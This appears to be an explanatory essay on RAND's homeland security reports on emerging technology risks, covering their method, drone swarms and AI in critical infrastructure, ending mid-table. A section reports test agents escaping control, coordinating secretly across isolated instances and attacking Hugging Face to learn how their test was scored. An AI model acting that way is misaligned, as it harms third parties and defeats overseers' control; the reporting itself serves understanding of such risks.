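# The Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis Reports of the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center

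## What is the series, and what did the Department of Homeland Security want from it?

Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis is a series of short reports on what new technologies could mean for US domestic security. Daniel Gerstein, a senior policy researcher at the nonprofit research institution RAND, wrote them with a few colleagues at the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), which RAND operates under contract for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Each report assesses how available one technology will become over the next ten years and what threats, vulnerabilities and consequences could follow. The five public reports cover artificial intelligence in critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, transport and finance, whose failure would seriously harm the country), pandemics caused by deliberately engineered pathogens, drone swarms that coordinate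 with little human direction, crimes against children in the immersive online worlds known as the metaverse, and infrastructure's dependence on space.

### HSOAC and its customer

HSOAC is a federally funded research and development center, a privately run organization that does long-term research for a government agency under a special contract. This gives the agency analysts who know its business well but are not its employees. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set up such centers through the department's Under Secretary for Science and Technology. According to RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024), RAND operates four of these centers for various parts of the government, and DHS has a second center, for systems engineering. HSOAC is part of RAND's Homeland Security Research Division and assembles a team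 for each project from RAND's research staff of about 1,000.

HSOAC takes on research by mutual consent with DHS and organizes it as tasks, each with a task order number and a sponsoring office. The Coast Guard, for example, sponsored a study of how to make postings to its newest ships more attractive. The Science and Technology Directorate, the research arm of DHS (hereafter the Directorate), sponsored work on what Americans think of facial recognition and license plate readers. Each study therefore depends on someone in DHS wanting it and finding the money for it, and HSOAC has no standing commission to monitor technology in general.

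In fiscal 2023 those sponsors supplied a total of about $86 million. The emergency management agency FEMA supplied the most, $37.1 million. The Directorate was second with $22.2 million, roughly a quarter of the total, and the department's Management Directorate was third with $7.1 million. RAND breaks the money down by office, mission and field of research rather than by project, so these figures show the scale of the relationship but not what the series cost.

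The Directorate is small. In *Insight Session with Dr. Daniel Gerstein*, a slide presentation from his time as its deputy head, Gerstein (2013) put it at about 1,200 people, including contractors, and about 1.2 percent of the DHS budget. With those resources, it had to cover first responders, borders and maritime security, cyber, chemical and biological defense, explosives, and resilience. The figures are old, but they help explain why a research office in this position might pay for advice on which technologies to focus on.

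### The five reports

All the titles begin with "Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis", and the part after the colon names the technology.

- *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure*, by Gerstein and Erin Leidy, appeared in 2024. RAND's catalog record gives it 22 pages and the number RR-A2873-1. The full citation also appears in NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), an April 2024 notice from a standards organization for libraries and publishers.
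- *Synthetic Pandemics* is the work of Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy (2024), in *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*. It assesses the risk that someone could start a pandemic with an engineered virus.
- The drone report deals with intelligent swarms. The abstract, RAND's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, sets out the three periods it assesses: the next three years, three to five years, and five to ten years.
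- *The Space Domain and Critical Infrastructure* was out by March 2025, when a talk-show host gave it a segment, Steve Gruber's *Daniel M. Gerstein* (2025). The trade site New Space Economy lists it among RAND's publications on space.
- *Metaverse Concerns About Crimes That Involve Targeting and Exploitation of Children*, by Gerstein alone, came out on June 18, 2025, as RR-A2877-1.

No sixth title has surfaced.

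The document numbers are weak evidence of how RAND organized the work. Reports from a single RAND project often share a stem. For example, three HSOAC reports on climate change and national infrastructure are A1645-7, A1645-8 and A1645-9, and three on school safety are A1077-1 to A1077-3. The AI and metaverse reports have different but close stems, A2873 and A2877, so RAND may have set up each technology as a separate piece of work at about the same time, with a common method.

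### The assignment

The metaverse report, *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* (Gerstein, 2025), gives the clearest account of what DHS asked for. The research team was to develop a method for assessing technologies and their risks in a homeland security context, then use it to examine the effects of emerging technologies on DHS missions and capabilities. The stated benefit is modest: the method and analyses give DHS a basis for better understanding the technologies and their risks. The report mentions no decision that depended on the results.

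RAND's annual report describes a more practical purpose in its preview of fiscal 2024 projects. One project would continue research on emerging technologies, building on an earlier effort that had identified and ranked new and evolving risks. It would define those risks further and inform DHS decisionmakers about them, as well as about research and development opportunities and investments that could reduce the risks.

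This is very probably the project behind the series. The center, the department and the subject are the same, and the timing fits, since the AI report came out in the middle of fiscal 2024. But the entry, headed "Understanding the risks posed by emerging technologies", does not name a report, author, sponsoring office or task order, and HSOAC could have had two such projects at the same time. If this is the right project, DHS already had a ranked list of technology risks and wanted closer studies of some of them to help decide where to spend its research money. Otherwise, the only purpose on record is better understanding.

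The Directorate is the most likely sponsor within DHS, though this is an inference because RAND's public descriptions of the series mention only DHS as a whole. The Directorate is HSOAC's second-largest sponsor, and as the department's research arm, research opportunities fall within its work. The series also covers infrastructure, engineered pathogens, drones and crimes against children, which are the responsibility of different parts of DHS. An office with a single mission would have had little reason to order reports on all of them.

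*Development and Adoption of Emerging Technologies* (Wilson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), another HSOAC paper from the same period, was written to support the department's strategic plan for innovation, research and development. It describes three ideal states that DHS might aim for by 2030 in how it develops and adopts technology, and a reader can look for those ideas in the plan. RAND names no equivalent document for Gerstein's series, which makes the series' influence harder to trace.

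Readers can also easily confuse the series with HSOAC's assessment of global catastrophic risk, which RAND lists separately in the same preview. Congress required that assessment through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which directs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. HSOAC's work covers severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from AI. Pandemics and AI appear in both projects, but the projects' conclusions are not interchangeable. Gerstein's reports look ten years ahead, start from a technology rather than a catastrophe, and include harms, such as crimes against individual children, that would never qualify as global catastrophes.

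### Gerstein's past at DHS

Before this work, Gerstein helped run the Directorate. The short biography published by Steve Gruber says he served as both its deputy under secretary and its acting under secretary. The law has the Secretary establish centers like HSOAC through the under secretary. Gerstein has therefore been both a senior official in the department that buys the research and a researcher who supplies it.

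That experience is useful for someone writing for DHS, because Gerstein knows what the department can act on and which of its components would have to act. It also carries a fairly ordinary risk that a former head of a research office will share that office's view of what counts as a threat and be slow to conclude that a technology is none of its concern. The center's business model adds to this risk, since RAND presents a long-term strategic partnership with the sponsor as one of the main benefits of the arrangement.

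RAND has rules to counter this. Every research report goes through peer review, and RAND attaches a notice that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of clients and sponsors. In the annual report, RAND writes more bluntly, "We might not tell you what you want to hear". Nothing on the public record suggests that DHS steered any of the conclusions. Still, the safeguard is internal, because RAND runs the review and also depends on the contract. A good reviewer will catch a weak argument or a missing source, but cannot check a forecast about 2034.

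### Evidence of use

HSOAC's other projects provide documented examples of how its work has been used. After the study of postings to new ships, the Coast Guard introduced incentive pay for the crews. In January 2022 an HSOAC team told the Coast Guard how it could work with Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks fishing vessels, and by December the two had signed an agreement. The committee report accompanying the House homeland security spending bill for fiscal 2023 cited HSOAC's work on risks to essential national functions. The researchers who studied public attitudes to new technology for the Directorate briefed its leaders, who then wanted a follow-on study.

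No DHS plan that cites Gerstein's series has surfaced, nor has a funding decision based on it or a record of a briefing to DHS officials. The annual report that contains the earlier examples covers fiscal 2023, and HSOAC's list of publications for that year includes none of the five reports. They had not yet had a chance to influence anyone, so their absence from the annual report is not evidence against the series.

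RAND records two meetings between Gerstein and congressional staff. In one, he and a colleague, Aaron Davenport, discussed international cooperation against narcotics, mainly fentanyl smuggling, which is unrelated to the series. In the other, staff asked Gerstein about possible uses of AI in biotechnology and in the control of arms and exports, and he gave his view of the threats that new technology could pose to the country over the next ten years. The series has the same subject and ten-year horizon, and he may well have drawn on research for it. RAND does not link the meeting to the series, and congressional staff are in any case a different audience from the department that commissioned the work.

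The reports have had some circulation outside DHS. A preparedness library run by the US health department lists the pandemic report, though no users had commented on the entry. NISO told its readers about the AI report, but RAND is a voting member of NISO. Gerstein also co-wrote, with many others, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the report of a Georgetown University workshop that Microsoft paid for. It clearly overlaps with the AI report, which was published a few months earlier. The AI report may have led to his involvement, but it is just as likely that the organizers invited him as a former DHS official who works on the subject. This is evidence that people came across the reports or knew their author, but it does not show that anyone changed a plan because of them.

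The best sign that DHS valued the work is that it continued. If the project in the annual report is the series, DHS received a ranking of technology risks and then paid for more research on them. Because the work is commissioned in separate tasks, this required a willing sponsor. How many times DHS renewed its support is unclear, since research takes so long to reach publication that a single order placed in 2023 could account for everything up to the metaverse report of June 2025.

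The arrangement that produced the series is still in place. In July 2026 RAND described HSOAC as operating under contract with DHS and included the Directorate among the recent sponsors of its homeland security research. RAND's *About the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center* lists AI and drones among the technologies the center studies. DHS could order a sixth report, or an update of the first five, under the same arrangement.

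## How does the method assess a technology?

Analysts first judge how available a technology will be. They then judge the risk in each scenario where someone misuses it or it fails. They do this for each of the three time windows, which together cover ten years.

A technology's availability depends on more than whether it exists. A device can work well in a laboratory and still be unobtainable for anyone likely to misuse it, and a cheap, legal, well-tested product can remain unused because nobody wants it.

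### Technology availability

The AI report's research questions, as listed by NISO, include five factors that make up availability. RAND's public summaries do not define these factors, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough.

- Science and technology maturity is how well the technology works and how close it is to routine use. Progress raises the assessment. Dependence on some other unfinished technology lowers it.
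- Use case, demand and market forces are about whether people want the technology enough to pay for it. Products with many buyers tend to get cheaper and better, while a product without a market can stay rare for years after engineers have shown that it works.
- Resources are the money, skilled people, equipment and materials going into the technology. A shortage of any of them slows it down.
- Policy, legal, ethical and regulatory impediments work in the opposite direction from the other factors, since more of them means less availability. Gerstein expects few for metaverse technologies, which raises their availability.
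- Technology accessibility is how easily a particular user can obtain the technology and operate it. Low prices and simple controls raise it, and secrecy or a need for long training lowers it.

A technology's risk to homeland security depends heavily on who uses it. An army and a criminal gang have very different access to the same technology. Laws also affect users differently. A ban on flying near airports restricts a delivery company, but it doesn't stop someone who already intends to commit a crime.

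RAND expresses its published judgments in words such as "likely", "very likely" and "few". The public summaries contain no rating scale and do not explain whether some factors count for more than others or how RAND combines the five judgments into one. RAND says the researchers who wrote the AI report applied their own method and drew on literature about smart cities. This suggests that a few researchers rated the technology from published sources and did not poll a panel of experts, though the summary does not rule out interviews.

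### From availability to risk

The second stage divides each scenario into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is whoever might act, along with their intention and ability. The vulnerability is the weakness that would let them succeed, and the consequence is the harm that would follow. The same three parts apply to accidents, except that the threat is a failure instead of an attacker.

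Security analysts often write this as a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the expected loss if it does. With a 10 percent chance of an attempt each year, a 50 percent chance of success and a loss of $20 million, the risk is their product, $1 million a year. The public summaries of Gerstein's series use the same three components but give no such calculation. Estimating threat and vulnerability separately can make the answer badly wrong, because attackers look for weak targets and threat therefore depends partly on vulnerability.

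The last time window, five to ten years out, is the widest, which is sensible because forecasts are less accurate further into the future. The windows also suit a department that buys equipment for current problems and funds research on later ones.

### An invented example

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether criminals could use a swarm of twenty small drones to close a regional airport and demand money to stop. The case and its ratings are invented, not taken from Gerstein's drone report.

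| Factor (invented ratings) | Next three years | Three to five years | Five to ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology maturity | Medium | High | High |
| Use case, demand and market forces | Low | Medium | High |
| Resources | Medium | Medium | High |
| Freedom from legal and other impediments | Low | Low | Medium |
| Technology accessibility | Low | Medium | High |

Averaging the ratings, with low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, gives 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8 for the three windows, or roughly low, medium and high. Another analyst might rate the technology's availability by its weakest factor, which gives low, low and medium. A third might also use the weakest factor but drop the legal row, because extortionists do not care about aviation rules, and get low, medium and high again. The rule for combining the factors can therefore shift the airport's problem by a whole window, so it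 matters that the public summaries omit it.

In the scenario, the threat starts low, because few gangs could run a swarm, and rises to medium and then high as ready-made kits go on sale. Vulnerability is high for the first five years, since the airport cannot stop twenty drones at once, and falls to low after it installs defenses. The consequence is medium throughout, with canceled flights and lost revenue but few injuries. On the same 1-to-3 scoring, the risk is 6 in the first window, 12 in the second and 6 in the third. An assessment based only on availability would have predicted that the risk would keep rising, because the drones are easiest to get in the third window.

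### The drone swarm report

In the abstract of an early 2024 report on swarms, Gerstein notes that drones, both singly and in swarms, have spread into many uses over the past 25 years, and concludes that they are a current and growing threat. The abstract contains no ratings for any factor, scenario or window. Its conclusion is consistent with a risk that rises across all three windows, but almost any forecast about drones made in 2024 would be too.

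Gerstein describes such scenarios more fully in a later RAND commentary, *Responding to President Trump's Recent Executive Orders on Drones* (2025). Attackers could use drones to destroy or disrupt infrastructure or to steal data from it. Swarms could cause mass casualties at large gatherings, and smugglers could use drones along the southern border to carry contraband and watch the police. Gerstein also mentions assassination by a single piloted drone, and a micro drone that follows someone with a pass into a secure building.

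The commentary also covers vulnerability. About three million drones were operating in US airspace, and the authorities had trouble identifying them in flight. When people reported drones over several East Coast states in late 2024, official reassurances seem to have made the public more nervous. This explains why Gerstein treats the problem as current, though it doesn't supply the missing ratings.

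The report's nearest window closes around early 2027, so we can now compare it with a good deal of evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) that swarms were then limited to simple missions such as aerial light shows.

By 2025, units fighting Russia had used one swarm system more than 100 times, sending three to eight drones at a time against Russian positions, according to a report relayed by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The Cipher Brief still expected true AI-driven swarms to come later, whether in a month or in three years. In July 2025, RAND published Gerstein's similar view that future swarms would "communicate among individual drones and respond to external stimuli". China had largely lagged in this research, according to CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in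 Future Warfare* (2025), though Chinese military writings from 2019 to 2024 showed an intention to speed up.

Whether the forecast has come true depends on the definition of a swarm, which experts dispute. *Defining Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Swarms*, from the US defense information center DSIAC, notes that definitions vary even within the Department of Defense. GAO's broad definition covers anything from a few drones to thousands, coordinating through algorithms and local sensors with minimal human intervention. The small groups in Ukraine would probably qualify. A writer in War on the Rocks, a military affairs magazine, argues that a true swarm must adapt in real time without a central controller, a lead drone or an internet connection. The accounts from Ukraine do not establish that the drones there can do this.

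Small, early swarms appear to have entered combat within the first window, but none of these accounts describes a large, autonomous swarm in combat or an intelligent swarm attacking a target inside the United States. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, find that armed forces can now fight with large quantities of cheap, expendable unmanned systems, but a large number of drones is not necessarily a swarm.

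The most alarming drone attack of the period did not depend on swarming. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces struck five Russian airbases with 117 small quadcopters, which they had hidden in trucks and launched from close to the bases. The truck drivers did not know what they were carrying. Kallenborn and Sullivan (2025) describe the attack in *From Autonomy to Swarms*, an article for Homeland Security Today, and distinguish mass attacks of this sort from true swarms, in which the drones communicate and collaborate. They expect swarming to bring tactical advantages, but also to make an attack more expensive and harder to carry out. An attacker who can get ordinary drones close to the target may therefore see little reason to pay for the coordination.

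In the RAND commentary, Gerstein warned that criminals or terrorists could copy the operation. According to the commentary, Ukraine produced 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022, 300,000 in 2023 and perhaps 4 million in 2024. A method that starts from a named technology has trouble with this kind of threat, because DHS might still prepare for the wrong drones even if the method's forecasts for intelligent swarms could prove right in every time window.

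### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

The method's main appeal is that it applies the same questions to every technology. Without it, someone at DHS weighing drones against engineered viruses would have to read specialists who use different terms and consider different time periods.

Assessing demand separately from technical progress is also a good decision, because forecasters who look only at engineering tend to assume that whatever can be built will spread. Gerstein expects metaverse technologies to become more capable and cheaper, but treats the timing of the metaverse's growth as speculative because it depends largely on use case, demand and market forces.

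Comparing the technologies requires consistent ratings as well as shared headings. A "high" for drones has to mean the same as a "high" for viruses, which won't happen automatically when the reports have different co-authors. According to RAND, HSOAC ranked emerging risks in an earlier effort, but the public summaries of this series do not rank its five technologies.

The factors also overlap. Demand attracts investment, which pays for research, and the resulting products are cheaper and easier to get. Anyone who rates each factor separately and adds up the results may count one cause four times. For example, RAND describes three pillars in the drone order that President Trump signed in June 2025: rules that let drones into national airspace, commercial use at scale, and a stronger domestic drone industry. These correspond closely to fewer impediments, more demand and more resources, so the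 order would improve three ratings, and a reversal by a later president would lower all three.

The hardest problem is checking the results. For example, Gerstein and Leidy label a forecast in the AI report, which runs to the end of its ten-year period, "very likely". US intelligence agencies have a written standard that defines the phrase as a probability of 80 to 95 percent, but it is unclear from the public summaries whether Gerstein and Leidy meant the same. Without a number, a reader cannot tell a slightly overconfident forecaster from a very overconfident one. Even with a number, one forecast would not be enough to judge accuracy, because unlikely things happen, but a reader could count how many of a few dozen "very likely" forecasts came true.

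HSOAC has made more checkable forecasts elsewhere. In its study of climate change and essential national functions, described by RAND, researchers found that public safety and water supply could be at risk of moderate disruption by 2030, and that all 27 functions they studied would see at least minimal disruption by 2100. "Could be at risk" is vague, but the forecast includes the functions, the level of disruption and the date, so people can check it in 2030. In a study of access cards for port workers, another HSOAC team grouped consequences by observable features of each facility, and researchers later used the approach to assess the risk of small drones to infrastructure. HSOAC therefore already had a way to assess part of the drone problem using facts an outsider can verify.

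Other RAND researchers have addressed who does the rating. Del Castello and Willis (2025), in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent*, asked experts to judge the current and near-term maturity of eight biotechnologies, then traced how each could make it easier for a group without government backing to create a biological agent. They call the method transparent and repeatable, and it should show which technology lowers which barrier. Its weakness is that the results depend on who is on the panel, and they acknowledge that future work should consult a broader variety of experts. Another team can, however, convene a new panel and see whether the answers change.

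### The National Academies' framework

The most useful comparison is with a framework for a single field, synthetic biology. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published it in the 2018 report *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. The committee rated its concern about various things an attacker might do with synthetic biology on four factors: usability of the technology, usability as a weapon, requirements of actors, and potential for mitigation. It then ranked them, placing near the top re-creating known dangerous viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and engineering microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body.

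Usability of the technology largely overlaps with Gerstein's maturity and accessibility. The requirements of actors are more specific than his resources factor, because the committee asked what expertise, equipment and organization an attacker would need, which can be very different from how much money is going into the field. For example, investing billions of dollars in vaccines does not by itself enable a terrorist to obtain a virus.

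None of the five availability factors corresponds to usability as a weapon. Gerstein's method doesn't address questions such as whether someone could produce and deliver an agent, and how predictable the effects would be, until the scenarios. Potential for mitigation is related to vulnerability but broader, since it includes the ability to deter an attack, recognize it, trace it to its source and limit the damage. For a department with a research budget, this may be the most valuable of the four, because money is better spent on a serious danger that better detection would greatly reduce than on an equally serious one that nobody knows how to counter.

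Gerstein's method has some advantages. It covers markets and law, which affect how fast a technology spreads beyond specialists, and it assigns its judgments to dated periods. It also works for subjects such as the metaverse, for which "usability as a weapon" would be a strange criterion. The National Academies committee could produce a ranking partly because everything on its list belonged to one science. Its ratings, like Gerstein's, are expert judgments without probabilities, so they are no easier to score for accuracy later, but the ranking helps officials decide what to worry about first.

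Neither approach has become the accepted method. *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026), the National Academies' record of a workshop series, includes the questions of whether the United States has an effective national framework for evaluating emerging biotechnologies and what the components of one would be.

### The limits that Gerstein and his colleagues acknowledge

The researchers seem aware of some of these criticisms. Gerstein treats the metaverse's timelines as speculative and concedes that nobody can work out what share of online crimes against children is attributable to the metaverse, because offenders use it together with ordinary platforms. A precise consequence rating for the metaverse alone would therefore have been misleading.

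The pandemic report lists its assumptions. The Sociable's *Advances in biotech increase potential for synthetic pandemics, bioterror attacks* (2024) sets them out, alongside the site's own conspiratorial commentary. One assumption is that a state-backed terrorist group would face few limits. Another is that engineering a pathogen and attacking people with it would not necessarily start a pandemic. The researchers attribute that uncertainty to evolutionary pressure and random mutation. This is a reason to avoid a single number, because there is no record of past engineered pandemics from which to calculate one.

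The same defense is weaker for drones, which people buy, fly and measure every day. *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point, tracks how performance changed across 22 models that the manufacturer DJI sold between 2013 and 2024. These data could support at least the maturity and accessibility ratings. An analyst could forecast, for each window, how far a drone at a given price will fly and how much it will carry, and anyone could check the forecast against a catalog.

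## What did the artificial intelligence report find, and how do its forecasts look in 2026?

In the AI report, published in April 2024, Gerstein and Leidy made two main forecasts. They expected AI to spread through most of society, including critical infrastructure, and thought that ten years later it would very likely still be artificial narrow intelligence, meaning AI that performs particular tasks. The first forecast has easily held up. The second could still prove right, but by December 2026 "very likely" looks too confident.

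### Why smart cities?

A smart city uses sensors, networks and software to run services such as traffic, power and waste collection. Gerstein and Leidy relied on writing about these cities to work out how AI would enter infrastructure. According to prog.world's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, a blog post about the report, they see the first uses of AI in a city's infrastructure as the early stages of a smart city, and so treat smart cities as a blueprint for how AI will enter energy, health care, transport, agriculture and disaster management. The post also promotes Russian software, so it is a better guide to the report's topics than to its exact conclusions.

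This was a reasonable choice in 2024, when there were few past AI failures in infrastructure to study. It also had a precedent at DHS. *The Future of Smart Cities*, an earlier study from what is now the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), examined particular smart-city technologies to help planners anticipate risks. A city also has power, water, traffic control and emergency services in one place, so an analyst can see how a problem in one might spread to the others.

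However, writing on smart cities mostly concerns AI that a city installs for a set job, such as timing traffic lights. An analyst who starts from those systems will tend to imagine the AI of 2034 as better versions of them. General-purpose models, which anyone can rent and which can carry out long tasks on their own, are a different kind of product. Relying on smart-city sources may have made the forecast of narrow AI seem more reliable than it was.

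### Findings on availability

The report covers two use cases, one in which operators use AI to monitor and control infrastructure and one in which adversaries use AI to attack it.

On technical maturity, Gerstein and Leidy stress that AI is not a single technology. NISO reproduces their key finding that its progress depends on high-performance computing, advanced chips, robotics, machine learning, language processing, and the ability to collect and protect data. A shortage of advanced chips could therefore hold back AI in a power plant even if the software were ready. Prog.world reports that in 2024 machines already outperformed people at recognizing handwriting, speech and images, and had reached roughly 85 to 98 percent of human ability in common sense, basic mathematics and writing code.

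Gerstein and Leidy expected strong demand, with AI becoming as common as the internet and mobile phones. Hospitals, banks, transport companies and manufacturers were already using it. Among resources, they worried most about data, a concern that overlapped with the legal impediments. Writers and artists were objecting to the unpaid use of their work, and Gerstein and Leidy thought developers might have to leave out valuable protected material. They also expected AI to face the same problems as earlier information technologies, including cybersecurity and the protection of personal data and trade secrets.

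Gerstein and Leidy illustrated accessibility with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which attracted casual users to a technology that had mostly interested researchers. Users soon found errors, and the developers had to correct them quickly. Gerstein and Leidy expected early versions of AI to enter infrastructure in much the same way. That forecast is worrying because discovering mistakes after release is much riskier for a water utility than for a chatbot company.

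The general forecast of wide adoption is easy to check even without published ratings, and it was partly true when the report came out. Federal agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in infrastructure in assessments due in January 2024, according to GAO's review of them, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Most of the AI then in use supported work that was already partly automated, and the agencies expected more complex uses later.

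### Scenarios and policy options

Gerstein and Leidy expected the risks to accumulate as cities and utilities adopt more AI, because more people will learn to misuse it and will get better at it as the technology spreads. The two use cases overlap in the electricity grid. AI can learn patterns of consumption to predict demand and help operators balance supply, but the connected devices that supply its data also give hackers more ways in. AI can help defenders sort through signs of an attack, but attackers can also use it to find weaknesses and deceive staff. Once AI is embedded in many subsystems, a serious failure could do great damage. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, which makes it harder for the government to insist on security when it reduces efficiency.

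The first use case can also go wrong without an attack or a malfunction. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025) used game theory to model an electrical grid where a growing number of participants use AI to make decisions. They found that the spread of AI could make the grid less efficient if enough participants use it, nothing limits the actions open to them, and clearly inefficient decisions are possible. The finding comes from a model rather than a real grid, but it shows why checking each AI system separately may not be enough.

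According to prog.world, Gerstein and Leidy offer broad options. They say developers should state an AI system's goals and values clearly and build in constraints that keep it within human expectations. Researchers should learn more about unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabeled data, because its behavior is harder to trace. Developers should also help identify deepfakes by using generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and another learns to detect it.

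The advice about constraints fits the findings of Tapia and colleagues. The advice about goals and values is harder for DHS to act on, since neither DHS nor water utilities train the models that utilities buy. RAND researchers took a more practical approach in a July 2026 paper, arguing that a durable strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them. A utility can decide which controls to give an AI system and whether its staff can run the plant without it. Some of the federal assessments that GAO reviewed had already proposed such measures, including backup systems and kill switches.

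### Will AI still be narrow in 2034?

Gerstein and Leidy divide AI into artificial narrow intelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. RAND later used a demanding definition of AGI in its newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025): AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can.

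Under that definition, AI does not count as AGI if people are still better at even one kind of task. But "narrow" was already an awkward description in 2024 of a model that could translate a contract, write software and explain a medical scan. The scheme has no category for AI that is very capable across many fields but still worse than people at some things, as the leading models of 2026 seem to be.

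The best evidence against the forecast comes from mathematics. Gerstein and Leidy compared AI with people at basic mathematics. Two and a half years later, in October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. That same month, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

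A machine can be superhuman in mathematics and still be narrow, so tests of wider ability are more relevant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes a result from ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. In the announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model had used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. According to the software company MindStudio, the foundation cautioned that such a score does not prove general intelligence.

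Even people at OpenAI described the model very differently. On the day the model was released, the newsletter Latent Space reported that co-founder Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived, while his colleague Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted.

The strongest evidence for Gerstein and Leidy comes from tests of AI models on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important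 findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These tasks came from one organization with demanding standards, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Still, if AGI must be able to do any intellectual task that people can, AI that falls short on every one of these tasks is not AGI. So the forecast still holds for now, with more than seven years left.

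Forecasters disagree about how far AI will advance in those years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. That would prove Gerstein and Leidy's forecast wrong about four years before the end of the period it covers. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, giving a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

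Yet even Erdil's view is hard to reconcile with "very likely", which on the scale that US intelligence agencies use leaves at most a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Any chance of AGI arriving between 2029 and the end of the forecast period in 2034 adds to that figure. Gerstein and Leidy could still be right, but DHS should not plan as though AI will almost certainly remain narrow.

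### Harm without an adversary

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had escaped the company's control, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The independent evaluator METR sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

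The agents attacked Hugging Face, a third party, during a test set by OpenAI. Neither use case in the AI report covers this well, because the agents were not monitoring or controlling infrastructure for an operator, and no adversary had told them to attack. The incident shows that an AI system can choose an outside target without anyone instructing it to. It does not show that such agents would disrupt essential services, because Hugging Face does not provide one.

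This also makes the threat harder to assess. An analyst can usually ask what an enemy wants and what might deter it. Here there was no human attacker to deter, and the company running the agents did not want to harm the target. The threat of punishment could only have worked by making the company more careful in its testing.

Gerstein and Leidy acknowledged the possibility that AI could escape human control. According to prog.world, they mention warnings that AI might develop goals opposed to humanity's, and note that such scenarios may become more likely as AI enters everyday life. But they had no use case in which to assess these scenarios. In October 2025, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence also published an exercise on this problem. In the scenario, as RAND describes it, AI exerts control over robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power.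 RAND paid for the exercise from gifts and its own income.

DHS had a somewhat better set of categories before the AI report appeared. In December 2023, CISA divided the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI's design and implementation. The last category includes unintended behavior that harms infrastructure, so it could cover a rogue agent. But an agency that starts by listing how its own sector uses AI could still miss the danger. An inventory of AI at water utilities would not include a technology company's test of AI agents, even if those agents could reach a utility's computers.

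### The federal assessments

An October 2023 executive order gave the nine federal agencies responsible for infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors, and they used CISA's categories to do so. GAO then examined all 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, against six activities that it considered the foundation of a sound assessment.

| Activity | Assessments that fully met it, out of 17 | Shortfall |
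|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 met it partially |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 met it partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 did not meet it |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 | 7 met it partially, 10 not at all |

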